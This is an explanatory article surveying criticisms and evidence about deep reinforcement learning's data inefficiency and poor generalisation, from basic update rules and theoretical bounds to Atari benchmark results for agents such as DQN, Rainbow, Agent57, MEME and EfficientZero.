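# Data inefficiency and poor generalisation in deep reinforcement learning: the criticisms and the evidence

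## How deep reinforcement learning learns, and the two complaints against it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the outcome, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) uses a neural network to choose the actions, so the agent can work from raw inputs such as screen pixels. Researchers have used it to play Atari games, Go and Dota 2, to control robots and to train large language models.

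Critics have complained for years that deep reinforcement learning needs far more experience than a person does to learn the same task, and that what it learns tends to break when the inputs, the rules or the opponents change. Irpan (2018), then working on robotics at Google, set out both complaints at length in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. The learning rules explain much of both problems.

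### States, returns and two update rules

At any moment the environment is in some state s, such as the positions of the pieces on a board or the angle and speed of every joint in a robot. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r, which is often zero. An environment step is one action and one observation (on Atari, usually four video frames). An episode is a run of steps from start to finish, and its length is the horizon. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that maps its observations to actions. In deep RL the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

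The agent tries to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards of the whole episode and usually counts later ones for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

Q-learning, one of the two main families of algorithm, estimates how good each action is. Q(s, a) stands for the return to expect from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm corrects its estimate:

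Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the best action a′ available in the next state. The target is r plus this estimate multiplied by the discount factor γ. It is a slightly better-informed guess at the same quantity as Q(s, a), because it includes a reward that has actually been observed. The bracket is the difference between the target and the old estimate, which is treated as an error, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error to correct at once. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next action has an estimated value of 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, the error is 3.5, and the estimate moves from 2 to 2.35.

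No table could hold a separate entry for every possible screen image, so deep RL replaces the table with a network. Training minimises the squared error between the network's estimate and the target, averaged over past steps drawn from a store called the replay buffer (Korkmaz, 2024, *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A second copy of the network, called the target network, supplies the max term in the target.

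Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. If J(θ) is the average return of the policy with weights θ, the simplest version, REINFORCE, climbs in this direction, which the Stanford course notes *Policy Gradients* derive:

∇J(θ) = E [ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R ]

The E is an average over rollouts, which are complete attempts at the task by the current policy. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that would make the action taken at step t more likely. Σ adds these changes up over the steps, and R, the return of the whole rollout, scales them all. Actions from a rollout that scored well become more probable. In practice, programmers subtract a baseline from R, such as the average return, so that actions from a worse-than-usual rollout become less probable.

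Neither formula describes the environment, so the same method can work for both Pong and a robot arm. As Irpan observed, this is also why the agent uses samples to learn things that a programmer could have written in.

### Ten choices and one reward

Suppose an agent must choose left or right ten times in a row. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences earns a reward of 1, which arrives at the end. An agent that plays at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, or once in 10,240 environment steps. After 1,024 attempts, there is still a 37% chance that it has never seen a reward.

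An agent rewarded only for success learns nothing until it first succeeds. If its value estimates all start at zero, every Q-learning target is zero and so is every error. In the policy gradient, R is zero and multiplies every other term, so the gradient is zero too. An attempt that gets nine of the ten necessary choices right therefore produces the same update as one that gets none right.

The agent learns slowly even from its first success. One-step Q-learning raises only the value of the tenth choice, and further updates have to carry that value back through the other nine, though replaying the stored attempt can do this without new experience. The policy gradient makes all ten choices slightly more likely at once. If the probability of each right choice rises from 50% to 55%, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is still only about one in 395.

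With twenty choices, the chance that random play gets them all right falls below one in a million. If a reward followed each right choice, a single attempt would reveal which choices were right, and the next could be perfect. The sparse, delayed reward is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of decisions. Engineers can add intermediate rewards by hand, a practice called reward shaping, but this carries some risk. Irpan describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack Lego bricks but learned to tip the red brick over, because it was rewarded for the height of that brick's underside.

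The agent also gathers its own data, which adds to the difficulty of sparse reward. In Irpan's words, "Your data comes from your current policy." The agent collects useless data if it explores too much and can settle into a bad habit if it explores too little. Irpan gives the example of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for forward speed, which in one run ended up travelling on its back. He guesses that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, and that a hard push while falling then produced a backflip that earned slightly more. By then, he suggests, learning to run would have meant abandoning a behaviour that already earned reward.

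Supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, avoids this problem. Chaudhry and Ren attribute the difference to data reuse in *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, their notes on a lecture by the machine-learning theorist Sham Kakade. A researcher can score every candidate classifier on one fixed set of labelled photographs, and the number of photographs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But in reinforcement learning, the experience that one policy collects may be nearly useless for judging another policy that visits different states.

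The targets in Q-learning also change during training, because they include the network's own estimates, which each update alters. As a result, according to *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025), a network can fit the stored data well and still be wrong about the states its newer policy visits, and the constantly changing targets contribute to plasticity loss, a gradual decline in the network's ability to learn.

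Policy gradients are more affected by noise than Q-learning is. A single number scales the update for the entire rollout, so a good opening followed by a blunder gets a low score, which makes the good moves less likely as well as the blunder. Only averaging over many rollouts separates them. Q-learning results also depend on chance. Irpan ran one Q-learning algorithm ten times on a simple pendulum-balancing task, changing only the random seed, and three of the runs failed.

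### What theory proves

A theorem shows that the ten-choice problem is close to the worst case. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, define sample complexity as the number of steps an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. For problems without randomness, with A actions and T steps, they prove that some algorithm always needs at most T × Aᵀ/2 steps (rounding Aᵀ/2 up), and that for every algorithm there is a problem on which it needs at least that number minus T. For ten binary choices, the two bounds are 5,120 and 5,110 steps. Random play needs about 7,100 steps for an even chance of a first success, so a search that never repeats itself is only somewhat better.

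Kearns and Singh proved in 1998 that an agent can find a nearly optimal policy using a number of samples polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. But the tree of ten choices already has 2,047 states, and each further choice roughly doubles that number. So in large problems the agent has to generalise from states it has seen to states it has not.

A good representation does not guarantee that an agent can learn from few samples. Suppose that the true value of every action is exactly a weighted sum of d known features, so the agent only has to find the weights. In supervised learning this would be linear regression, one of the easiest learning problems. In reinforcement learning, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) that the number of samples needed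 can still grow exponentially in d or in the horizon H, whichever is smaller. Wang, Wang and Kakade then showed in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) that the number can grow exponentially even if the best action in each state beats the second best by a fixed margin. In their construction, only one of exponentially many actions reveals any information before the last step, and each step has at least a one-in-four chance of ending the episode. Over twenty steps, an agent that has not found that action has at most a 0.3% chance of reaching the end, where it could learn something.

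Polynomially many samples are enough under stronger assumptions, either that the environment has no randomness or that the features satisfy a stricter condition called linear Bellman completeness. Chaudhry and Ren attribute such positive results to the reuse of data, because the assumptions let the agent use experience from one policy to evaluate others. They also report that the bound of Wang, Wang and Kakade no longer holds if the agent can use a simulator and restart it from any state. Besides making data easier to collect, a simulator can therefore supply data that an agent could not get by going through one episode after another.

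These worst cases often do not resemble real tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues computed the complete state tables of 155 environments from Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid, three common sets of test games, with episodes limited to between 10 and 200 steps. In 104 of them, an agent could play optimally by always taking the action that would lead to the highest average return if all later play were random. PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. From this they developed the effective horizon, a measure that combines how far ahead an agent must search with how many random rollouts it needs to judge each option. The number of rollouts matters because the better action can be hard to detect. In the ten-choice problem, the right first move is also better under random play, but it leads to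 a reward only 1 time in 512, while the wrong move never does, so an agent needs hundreds of attempts to notice the difference. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extended the idea to environments with randomness.

This explains some of deep RL's success, but the explanation is not altogether flattering, because many benchmarks are easy in a specific sense. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that in an environment without randomness, an agent can learn a sequence of actions without needing to generalise.

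### Data and computation are separate costs

Sample efficiency is how well an agent performs for a given amount of interaction with its environment. It is a different matter from the amount of computation, and engineers can trade one for the other. The main lever is the replay ratio, the number of network updates for each environment step. Rybkin and colleagues measured the trade for three Q-learning-style algorithms on simulated control tasks. Writing σ for the replay ratio, they found that the data needed to reach a given level of performance follows

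D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^k

where β and k are constants fitted to the task. More updates per step squeeze more out of each observation, but D_min is a floor that no amount of recomputation gets under. The computing bill grows roughly with the size of the network, times the number of examples in each update, times σ, times D(σ). Which point on the curve is best depends on what a step costs. An hour on a real robot is expensive and an hour in a fast simulator nearly free. Simply turning σ up can make performance worse, and the researchers had to lower the learning rate and the batch size to match. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) adds the size of the network as another way to spend the same budget.

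In theory, an agent can have all the data it needs and still have no feasible way to compute what to do. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) proves an exponential lower bound on computation for problems that known algorithms can solve with only polynomially many samples.

### What can change, and what counts as coping

The complaint about generalisation is harder to pin down, since situations can differ in many ways. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in a test. For a self-driving car, the main kinds are changes in appearance, dynamics and goal. Dusk or rain changes how the road looks while the road stays the same, ice changes the dynamics so that the same turn of the wheel has a different result, and a new destination changes the goal. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination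 in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies a pure shift in dynamics, in which gravity or friction varies and the reward function stays fixed. A new opponent in a game counts as a changed goal for most practical purposes, because the old plan may no longer win. However, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the opponent can be treated mathematically as part of the dynamics.

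They also track changes in the starting state, such as an unfamiliar maze layout. Of the 55 test environments they catalogued, 42 varied the starting state and 29 the appearance, but only 20 varied the reward and 19 the dynamics. Changing a scene's appearance is easier than changing its physics. Up to that date, there was much more evidence about new appearances and layouts than about new rules and goals.

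Researchers usually report the generalisation gap, which is the average return on training situations minus the average return on held-out ones. The gap can mislead on its own, because an agent that plays at random is equally bad everywhere and so has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using it only alongside the test score. They also doubt that anyone can improve generalisation as a whole, since a method that helps with one kind of change may hurt with another.

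Tests of generalisation also differ in whether the agent can learn from the new situation. Zero-shot generalisation is how well it performs there without further training. Adaptation is how much it improves through experience there, either by changing the network's weights or by using its memory. An agent can fail a zero-shot test and still recover after an hour's practice. The boundary is slightly blurred, because Kirk and colleagues let an agent with memory adjust within a single test episode and still call the result zero-shot. They defend the strict test on practical grounds, because some agents cannot learn safely or quickly enough in a new situation and so have to perform well there from the start.

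### Irpan's case, and an early reply

Irpan drew his evidence on data inefficiency from the field's prominent results. Rainbow, a leading Atari agent of 2017, needed about 83 hours of play to match humans on the median game. Standard simulated-robot tasks took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn, even though the agent received the exact position and speed of each joint rather than images. A DeepMind project that taught simulated bodies to run obstacle courses used, by his estimate, 6,400 hours of processor time. He compared it with a 2012 method that controlled similar simulated bodies in near real time without training. He conceded that the comparison was unfair, because the older method planned with the physics simulator itself, but he thought this need not matter to someone who just wants the robot to move.

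His larger concession was that one can ignore sample efficiency where experience is easy to generate, as in games. But he argued that experience is hard to generate in most real-world settings, so his complaint about data is a claim about where deep RL is useful.

Irpan wrote that an agent tested in the environment it trained in is "free to overfit like crazy", and will probably do poorly in any other. In his own research, he and his colleagues trained an agent against a perfect opponent in a two-player mathematical game with a known perfect strategy. The agent reached a high standard, but its performance dropped against an imperfect opponent, which should have been easier to beat. In a laser-tag experiment by another group, pairs of agents learned to hunt each other. When the experimenters matched agents from separate training runs, which differed only in the random seed, the skill largely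 vanished. Irpan said openly that he picked these cases because they were failures, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Irpan did not think the problems were permanent, and his essay listed several possible remedies. Faster hardware would let an agent collect samples more quickly, though it would still need just as many. Extra learning signals would give the agent something to learn from between rewards. A learned world model, which predicts what the environment will do next, would let it practise on simulated experience, though he judged that models of images were usually too hard to learn. An agent could also start with supervised learning and then improve through reinforcement learning, as the original AlphaGo did, or use knowledge from earlier tasks to learn later ones faster. To reduce overfitting, he suggested training on many variations at once, so that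 exploiting a quirk of one variation would not be enough. He also allowed that poor generalisation may not matter. For example, the owners of a trading program that works only on the American stock market need not use it anywhere else.

Also in 2018, Andrey Kurenkov argued in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* that both problems arise because the agent starts from scratch. He compared the agent to a person who has never played any game and has to learn an unfamiliar one only from being told, after each match, whether they won. The usual defence of starting from scratch was that human knowledge might hold the agent back, and AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without human examples, seemed to support this. Kurenkov replied that an agent can begin with demonstrations or instructions and still improve on them through its own experience.

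About two years after Irpan's essay, Chen Tessler of the Technion in Israel replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that the field had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised. He cited sample-efficient algorithms, methods that learn from stored data or human preferences, and agents that worked in conditions that were not part of their training, such as OpenAI's robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube.

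Tessler used "works" to mean that training now succeeded consistently, where earlier some random seeds had succeeded and many had failed. This answers Irpan's complaint about instability. It does less to answer the complaint about data, because Tessler gave part of the credit to learning "at extreme rates of parallelism", which means gathering a great deal of experience at once. Irpan had already agreed that data hardly matters when so much experience can be gathered.

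Tessler's list of unsolved problems also gives a reason for caution about claims of progress. In published results, an algorithm called TD3 had failed completely to control a simulated humanoid. Tessler tuned its settings a little and got it to compete with the best methods of the day. He concluded that it was hard to tell how much of a newer method's advantage came from the idea and how much from the tuning. In *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021) described successful real-world deployment as a test that most deep RL models had yet to pass.

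## Atari with long training: how much play the agents needed

Atari games have the longest record of how much experience deep RL agents need. The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) offered hundreds of these games as a test for general agents, which have no built-in knowledge of any one game. The games vary widely, and people outside the field wrote them for entertainment, so researchers could not tailor the games to their own methods. As Irpan pointed out, the games also come with a ready-made reward, the score. Most later work uses the same 57 games.

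### How DQN learns a game

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), published in 2015, was the first deep RL agent to play many of these games at a human level. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes an agent that receives only the pixels, the list of possible actions and the score.

The program shrinks each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the latest four, so the network's input shows which way a ball is moving. The network outputs an estimate of Q for each joystick action. At the start, the agent picks every action at random to explore. Over the first four million frames, the share of random choices falls to one in ten, and for the rest the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The emulator repeats the chosen action for all four frames of an environment step.

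The replay buffer holds the last million steps. After every four new steps, the agent draws 32 stored steps at random and applies the Q-learning update to them, so on average it learns from each step about eight times. Random draws also break up runs of nearly identical screens. When the DeepMind team turned off the replay buffer, performance fell sharply.

The program updates the target network from the main one only at intervals. This keeps the targets fixed between updates while the estimates move towards them. The drawback is that what the main network learns does not affect the targets until the next update.

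DQN used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each one, so a network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. In the original tests, DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's level on over half of the 49. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall so that the ball bounced around behind it.

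### The human-normalised score

A thousand points may be excellent in one game and dreadful in another. Researchers therefore rescale each score so that random play is 0% and the human reference player is 100%:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

On Alien, random play scores 184.8 and the human reference is 7,128.0. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained an agent called BBF on about two hours of play, and it scored 1,092.4. The agent covered about 13% of the gap between random play and the human reference, since (1,092.4 − 184.8) / (7,128.0 − 184.8) = 907.6 / 6,943.2.

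On Breakout, the same agent scored 341.6 against a human reference of 30.0, which comes to 1,171%. The average of the two games is 592%, which is far from both scores. Researchers therefore often report the median game, but this also hides failures. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned world model, had a median of 2,382% but did no better than random play on Venture. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) also reported a capped average, which counts any score above 100% as 100%. An agent reaches 100% on this measure only if it at least matches the human reference on every game.

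### The data bill

After 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of continuous play, DQN reached only 79% of the human reference on the median game. A variant that predicts the whole distribution of possible returns, rather than just the average, reached 100% in about 70 million frames. Rainbow needed about 18 million, the 83 hours of play that Irpan cited.

Rainbow is DQN with six published improvements, including the distributional one. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) removed them one at a time and found that prioritised replay and multi-step learning mattered most. Prioritised replay draws the steps with the largest errors more often. Multi-step learning adds up three real rewards before relying on an estimate of the rest, so one update carries information about a reward back three steps instead of one. Rainbow equalled DQN's final performance after 7 million frames.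 It made no more updates per step than DQN, so it needed less data because its updates were better, not because it did more computation on the same data.

The median did not reflect performance on the hardest games. Agent57, which Badia and colleagues built at DeepMind, was the first deep RL agent to pass the human reference on all 57 games. It gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, which helps in games where the first reward may take hundreds of actions. It learns 32 policies, which differ in how much weight they give the bonus and how much they discount future rewards. The discount factors run from 0.99 to 0.9999. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of its value at 0.9999 but almost none at 0.99. A separate rule chooses the policy for each episode based on recent scores.

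Agent57 passed the reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames. It passed the last game, Skiing, after 78 billion. In Skiing the player steers through a series of gates, and each miss adds five seconds to the player's time, which the agent learns only at the end of the run. The reward is sparse and delayed, as in the ten-choice problem, but on a larger scale. Skiing also requires a high discount factor, which makes the returns noisier, and Badia and colleagues gave this noise as the reason the agent needed more data.

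Two years later, an overlapping team introduced MEME, a successor to Agent57 that needed less play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reported that MEME passed the human reference score on all 57 games within 390 million frames. MEME computes targets from the current network, which avoids the delay introduced by the target network, an older copy. To keep learning stable, it skips an update if the current estimate is already far from the older copy's and the update would push it further away. In tests on eight games, removing these two changes together hurt performance more than removing any other component. MEME also trains all 32 policies on every stretch of play, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced it.

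| Agent | Result | Frames per game | Play at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 79% on the median game | 200 million | 39 days |
| Distributional DQN (2017) | 100% on the median game | 70 million | 14 days |
| Rainbow (2017) | 100% on the median game | 18 million | 83 hours |
| Agent57 (2020) | Over 100% on all 57 games | 78 billion (slowest game) | 41 years |
| MEME (2022) | Over 100% on all 57 games | 390 million (slowest game) | 75 days |

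The "200x" in the title compares the number of frames each agent needed on its slowest game. The reduction was 35-fold on the median game and ranged from 9-fold on Road Runner to 721-fold on Skiing. At 200 million frames, MEME was above the human reference on 54 games, whereas DQN fell short of the human median with the same amount of training. But Kapturowski and colleagues still trained MEME separately on each game.

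### How fast was sample efficiency improving?

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, estimated the rate of this progress. Dorner fixed a level of performance, such as DQN's median score, and used published training curves to find how many frames each later algorithm needed to reach it. An exponential curve fitted to the best result at each date gave a doubling time for sample efficiency of 11 months at DQN's level, and between 10 and 18 months across the four levels tested.

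Over the same period, agents came to need less data to match earlier results, but the largest projects went from using 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months. Median scores rose roughly twice as fast without a limit on frames as they did at a fixed 200 million. Dorner concluded that about half of the apparent progress on Atari came from using more data.

The trend is only approximate, because published curves are noisy and Dorner did not rerun any of the algorithms or tune the older ones to learn quickly. Gains from tuning can be mistaken for gains from new algorithms. Other researchers made Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient on small budgets just by changing its settings, mainly by updating the network more often. The counts also leave out the play that researchers used while developing an agent. Progress was uneven as well, since the best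 result on the full set of games dated from 2018 and Dorner found no improvement in 2020. Such a trend also cannot continue for long, since on one simulated walking task it implied that an agent would soon learn from a single sample.

MEME came two and a half years after Agent57 and needed 35 times less play on the median game, which is equivalent to data efficiency doubling every six months. That is faster than Dorner's trend, but it probably overstates the field's progress, because Agent57's designers had put generality first and left data efficiency for later work.

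### Objections to the yardstick

The human reference score is not very demanding on many games. Toromanoff and colleagues (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced it with human world records. Rainbow's median score then fell from 223% to 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record on only two games. Badia and colleagues accepted that the standard reference may understate what people can do, but defended it as a mark of reasonable performance. On Skiing, however, the reference is hard to beat. It is −4,336.9 and the best possible score is −3,272, so even a perfect run would be worth only 108%. Part of the enormous amount of play Agent57 needed was therefore due to one unusually strong human score.

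World records are the right test of whether an agent is "superhuman", but they are of little use for judging data efficiency. The same is true of the usual human reference score, which records how well a person played but not how long that person took to learn. Irpan's remark that most people pick up an Atari game within a few minutes was an informal comparison, and picking up a game is easier than matching a professional tester.

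Another objection is that the games were originally deterministic. The same joystick movements from the same starting point always produced the same result, so an agent could in principle memorise a winning sequence without reacting to the screen. Experimenters usually varied only the start, by making the agent wait for a random number of steps (up to 30). *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how much evaluation methods differed between research groups and recommended "sticky actions". With these, the emulator repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one, which disrupts a memorised sequence.

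When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions and two other stricter rules, its median score as a percentage of the world records fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The drop was almost as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow under equal conditions, so a difference in test rules could be mistaken for several years of progress. But this objection does not invalidate the later results, since Kapturowski and colleagues got similar scores from MEME with sticky actions on.

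Finally, the agents trained and tested on the same game. Hessel and colleagues checked for overfitting by starting Rainbow from positions that human experts had reached, instead of the usual opening. Its median score fell from 223% to 153%, still well above the reference, which they took as a sign that it had partly overfitted to its usual routes through the games. This is a mild test because the rules and graphics stay the same, and trained agents can fail badly when experimenters alter the game itself.

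### Full-length training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept the 200-million-frame budget and sought higher scores or lower computing costs within it. DQN took nine and a half days to train on that many frames. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, did it in 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC. Their agent's interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of its scores, was 7.4 times the human reference across 60 games. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow*, raised that agent's interquartile mean by 35.6% by adding a form of memory that needs little computation, and training still finished within a day. The memory uses summaries of past screens produced by a network already trained to classify photographs, so this version does not learn entirely from scratch.

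Some Atari games are still hard for agents. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested an agent called Wayfarer on ten of these games, with sticky actions and 200 million frames per game. Wayfarer discovers skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder. It can then choose a whole skill as a single action, so it needs fewer decisions to get from one reward to the next. In Private Eye, reaching an important item takes about 600 correct decisions with ordinary actions. After 12 million frames, or 6% of training, one of Wayfarer's skills could reach it.

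Even so, Wayfarer's median score was only 69% of the human reference. That was better than Rainbow and about level with DreamerV3, a leading agent that trains inside a learned world model. No agent in the comparison scored above zero on Pitfall!, a game on which Agent57 and MEME had both beaten the human reference. Those two agents collected experience from many copies of the game at once, whereas Wayfarer plays a single copy. Lintunen and Machado knew of no single-copy agent that had ever scored above zero on Pitfall!

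## Atari in two hours of play: what cut the need for data

DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Atari 100k, which became the standard test of data efficiency. An agent gets 100,000 environment steps on each of 26 games, which is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes at normal speed. It learns each game separately and from scratch.

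Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) that the professional tester practised for about two hours before setting the human reference scores. Comparing agents with the tester is therefore fairer after two hours of play than after 200 million frames, although the tester also brought a lifetime of other experience. The choice of games makes the test easier, because Kaiser and colleagues kept only those on which their own agent or Rainbow beat random play within two hours of play. The set leaves out Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, which are notoriously hard to explore.

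Older agents learn very little from two hours of play. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, trained DQN on that amount of play and got 4.8% of the human reference on the median game.

### Practising in a learned model

Kaiser and colleagues' agent, SimPLe, does most of its practice in a learned simulation of the game. It first plays 6,400 real steps at random. A network called the world model then learns to predict the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the joystick action. A policy trains inside the world model with PPO. The improved policy plays another 6,400 real steps, the world model trains on those too, and the cycle repeats 15 times. By the end, the agent has taken about 15 million simulated steps and only 100,000 real ones.

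The world model takes its own predictions as input, so small errors grow. SimPLe therefore simulates only 50 steps at a time. Each simulation starts from a randomly chosen moment of real play, and an estimate of future reward accounts for what would have come after the last step. Simulations of 100 steps worked slightly worse. Small objects are also hard to predict. The ball in Pong covers only a few pixels, so a network trained to reduce its total error can learn mainly to predict the background. To counter this, Kaiser and colleagues excluded from the training error any pixel that the network already predicted with more than 97% confidence.

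On more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to match SimPLe's score, and on Freeway more than ten times as many. This was weaker evidence for world models than it looked, because Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow to do well after a million steps, not after 100,000. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) and Kielak (2020) each tuned it for the smaller budget, and each version beat SimPLe on 13 games and lost on 13. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledged this in a later version of their paper. They also found that SimPLe had no advantage over ordinary PPO once both had 500,000 steps.

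Most later world-model agents do not train on predicted pixels. DreamerV3 (Hafner and colleagues, 2023) compresses each screen into a compact description and predicts the next description. Its policy trains entirely on sequences of these predictions. Researchers have also used agents of this family on physical robots, where real steps are much harder to collect. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) reran DreamerV3 on Atari 100k in *From Observations to Events*. It averaged 115% of the human reference across games, but its median score was only 58%.

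DreamerV3 is weak at exploration, and Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, trace this to the way it learns. The world model becomes accurate only about situations that the policy visits. If it wrongly predicts that some untried action is useless, the policy avoids that action and no data ever correct the mistake. The model and the policy can then agree perfectly while the policy is far from the best one. Mete and colleagues added a term to the training that makes the model slightly too hopeful, by raising the probability of imagined outcomes that lead to more reward than expected. The agent then tries the promising actions, and real data correct the model where it was wrong. The average score on Atari 100k rose from 97% to 153%. (Their figure for plain DreamerV3 is 18 points below that of Peng and colleagues, which gives an idea of how much two measurements of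 one agent can differ.)

### Searching before each move

An agent can use a world model to choose its next action as well as to practise. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero designed to learn from less data. Before each move, EfficientZero searches possible sequences of actions in its learned model, focusing on the promising ones, and picks the best action it finds. The search results also serve as training targets for the policy, so the network learns to choose well faster than it would from rewards alone.

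MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, values and good actions, so the model gets little training signal when rewards are rare. EfficientZero also trains the model's prediction of the next state to match the representation that the network computes from the actual next screen, which provides a training signal at every step, even without a reward.

EfficientZero was the first agent to pass 100% of the human reference on both the average and the median after two hours of play, reaching 190% on average and 116% on the median game. On the same 26 games, DQN had reached 220% on average and 96% on the median game with 500 times as much data. But EfficientZero beat the human reference on only 14 of the 26 games. It also needed a lot of hardware. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, each run took about 8.5 hours on some 512 processor cores and four graphics processors.

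*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous control, such as setting the forces at a simulated robot's joints, and beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks. Mete and colleagues agree that agents that search often outperform agents that only practise in imagination, though they need more computation. They attribute the difference in performance partly to imagination-based agents exploring poorly.

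### Getting more out of each screen

An agent can benefit from predicting the future without using a model to plan. SPR (self-predictive representations) adds one task to Rainbow. The network uses the current screen and the next few actions to predict its own internal description of the screens that follow, then compares each prediction with the description it computes from the actual screen. To predict well, the network has to represent what changes in response to the joystick, which is usually what matters for the score. SPR's reported median score in 2021 was 41.5%, which was 55% higher than the previous best.

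SPR's prediction task is the same idea as EfficientZero's consistency requirement, and the evidence for it is fairly good. When Schwarzer and colleagues removed the task from a later and much stronger agent, performance fell substantially. They note that another group concluded in 2022 that such tasks do not help agents that learn from pixels, but their own result seems to contradict this.

DrQ uses image augmentation, a standard technique in image recognition. It shifts each stored screen by a few pixels in a random direction before the network trains on it. Such a shift does not change the best action, so the network should give the original and shifted screens the same values. Shifting the screens makes it harder for the network to memorise them individually, which is a danger when it trains on each one many times.

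Researchers dispute how much DrQ gained. Its designers reported a score 82% higher than that of Rainbow tuned for small budgets. But DrQ builds on a different agent, the dueling network of 2016, which estimates separately how good a situation is and how much each action adds. Korkmaz ran the dueling network without augmentation, using DrQ's settings. It came within 11% of DrQ's published score and was 15% better than DrQ in another group's rerun, so its score fell between the two DrQ results. Most of the 82% seems to have come from the choice of comparison.

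### Why more updates used to hurt

One way to reduce the data an agent needs is to raise its replay ratio, the number of learning updates it makes per step of play. DQN and Rainbow make only one update every four steps. For years, agents with much higher ratios tended to perform worse, even though they had the same experience to learn from. Researchers have found several overlapping causes.

Nikishin and colleagues (2022) described a primacy bias, in which an agent overfits to its earliest experience and cannot recover. They had an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then trained it on those steps for 100,000 updates before continuing with normal training. The agent still failed to learn after hundreds of thousands of new steps, because its network could no longer make good use of the new data.

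Sokar and colleagues (2023) found that more and more of the networks' neurons became dormant during training, giving almost no output whatever the input. Q-learning targets keep changing during training, and to test whether this was the cause, the researchers trained a network to classify photographs. The share of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed and rose when the researchers kept reshuffling them to imitate changing targets.

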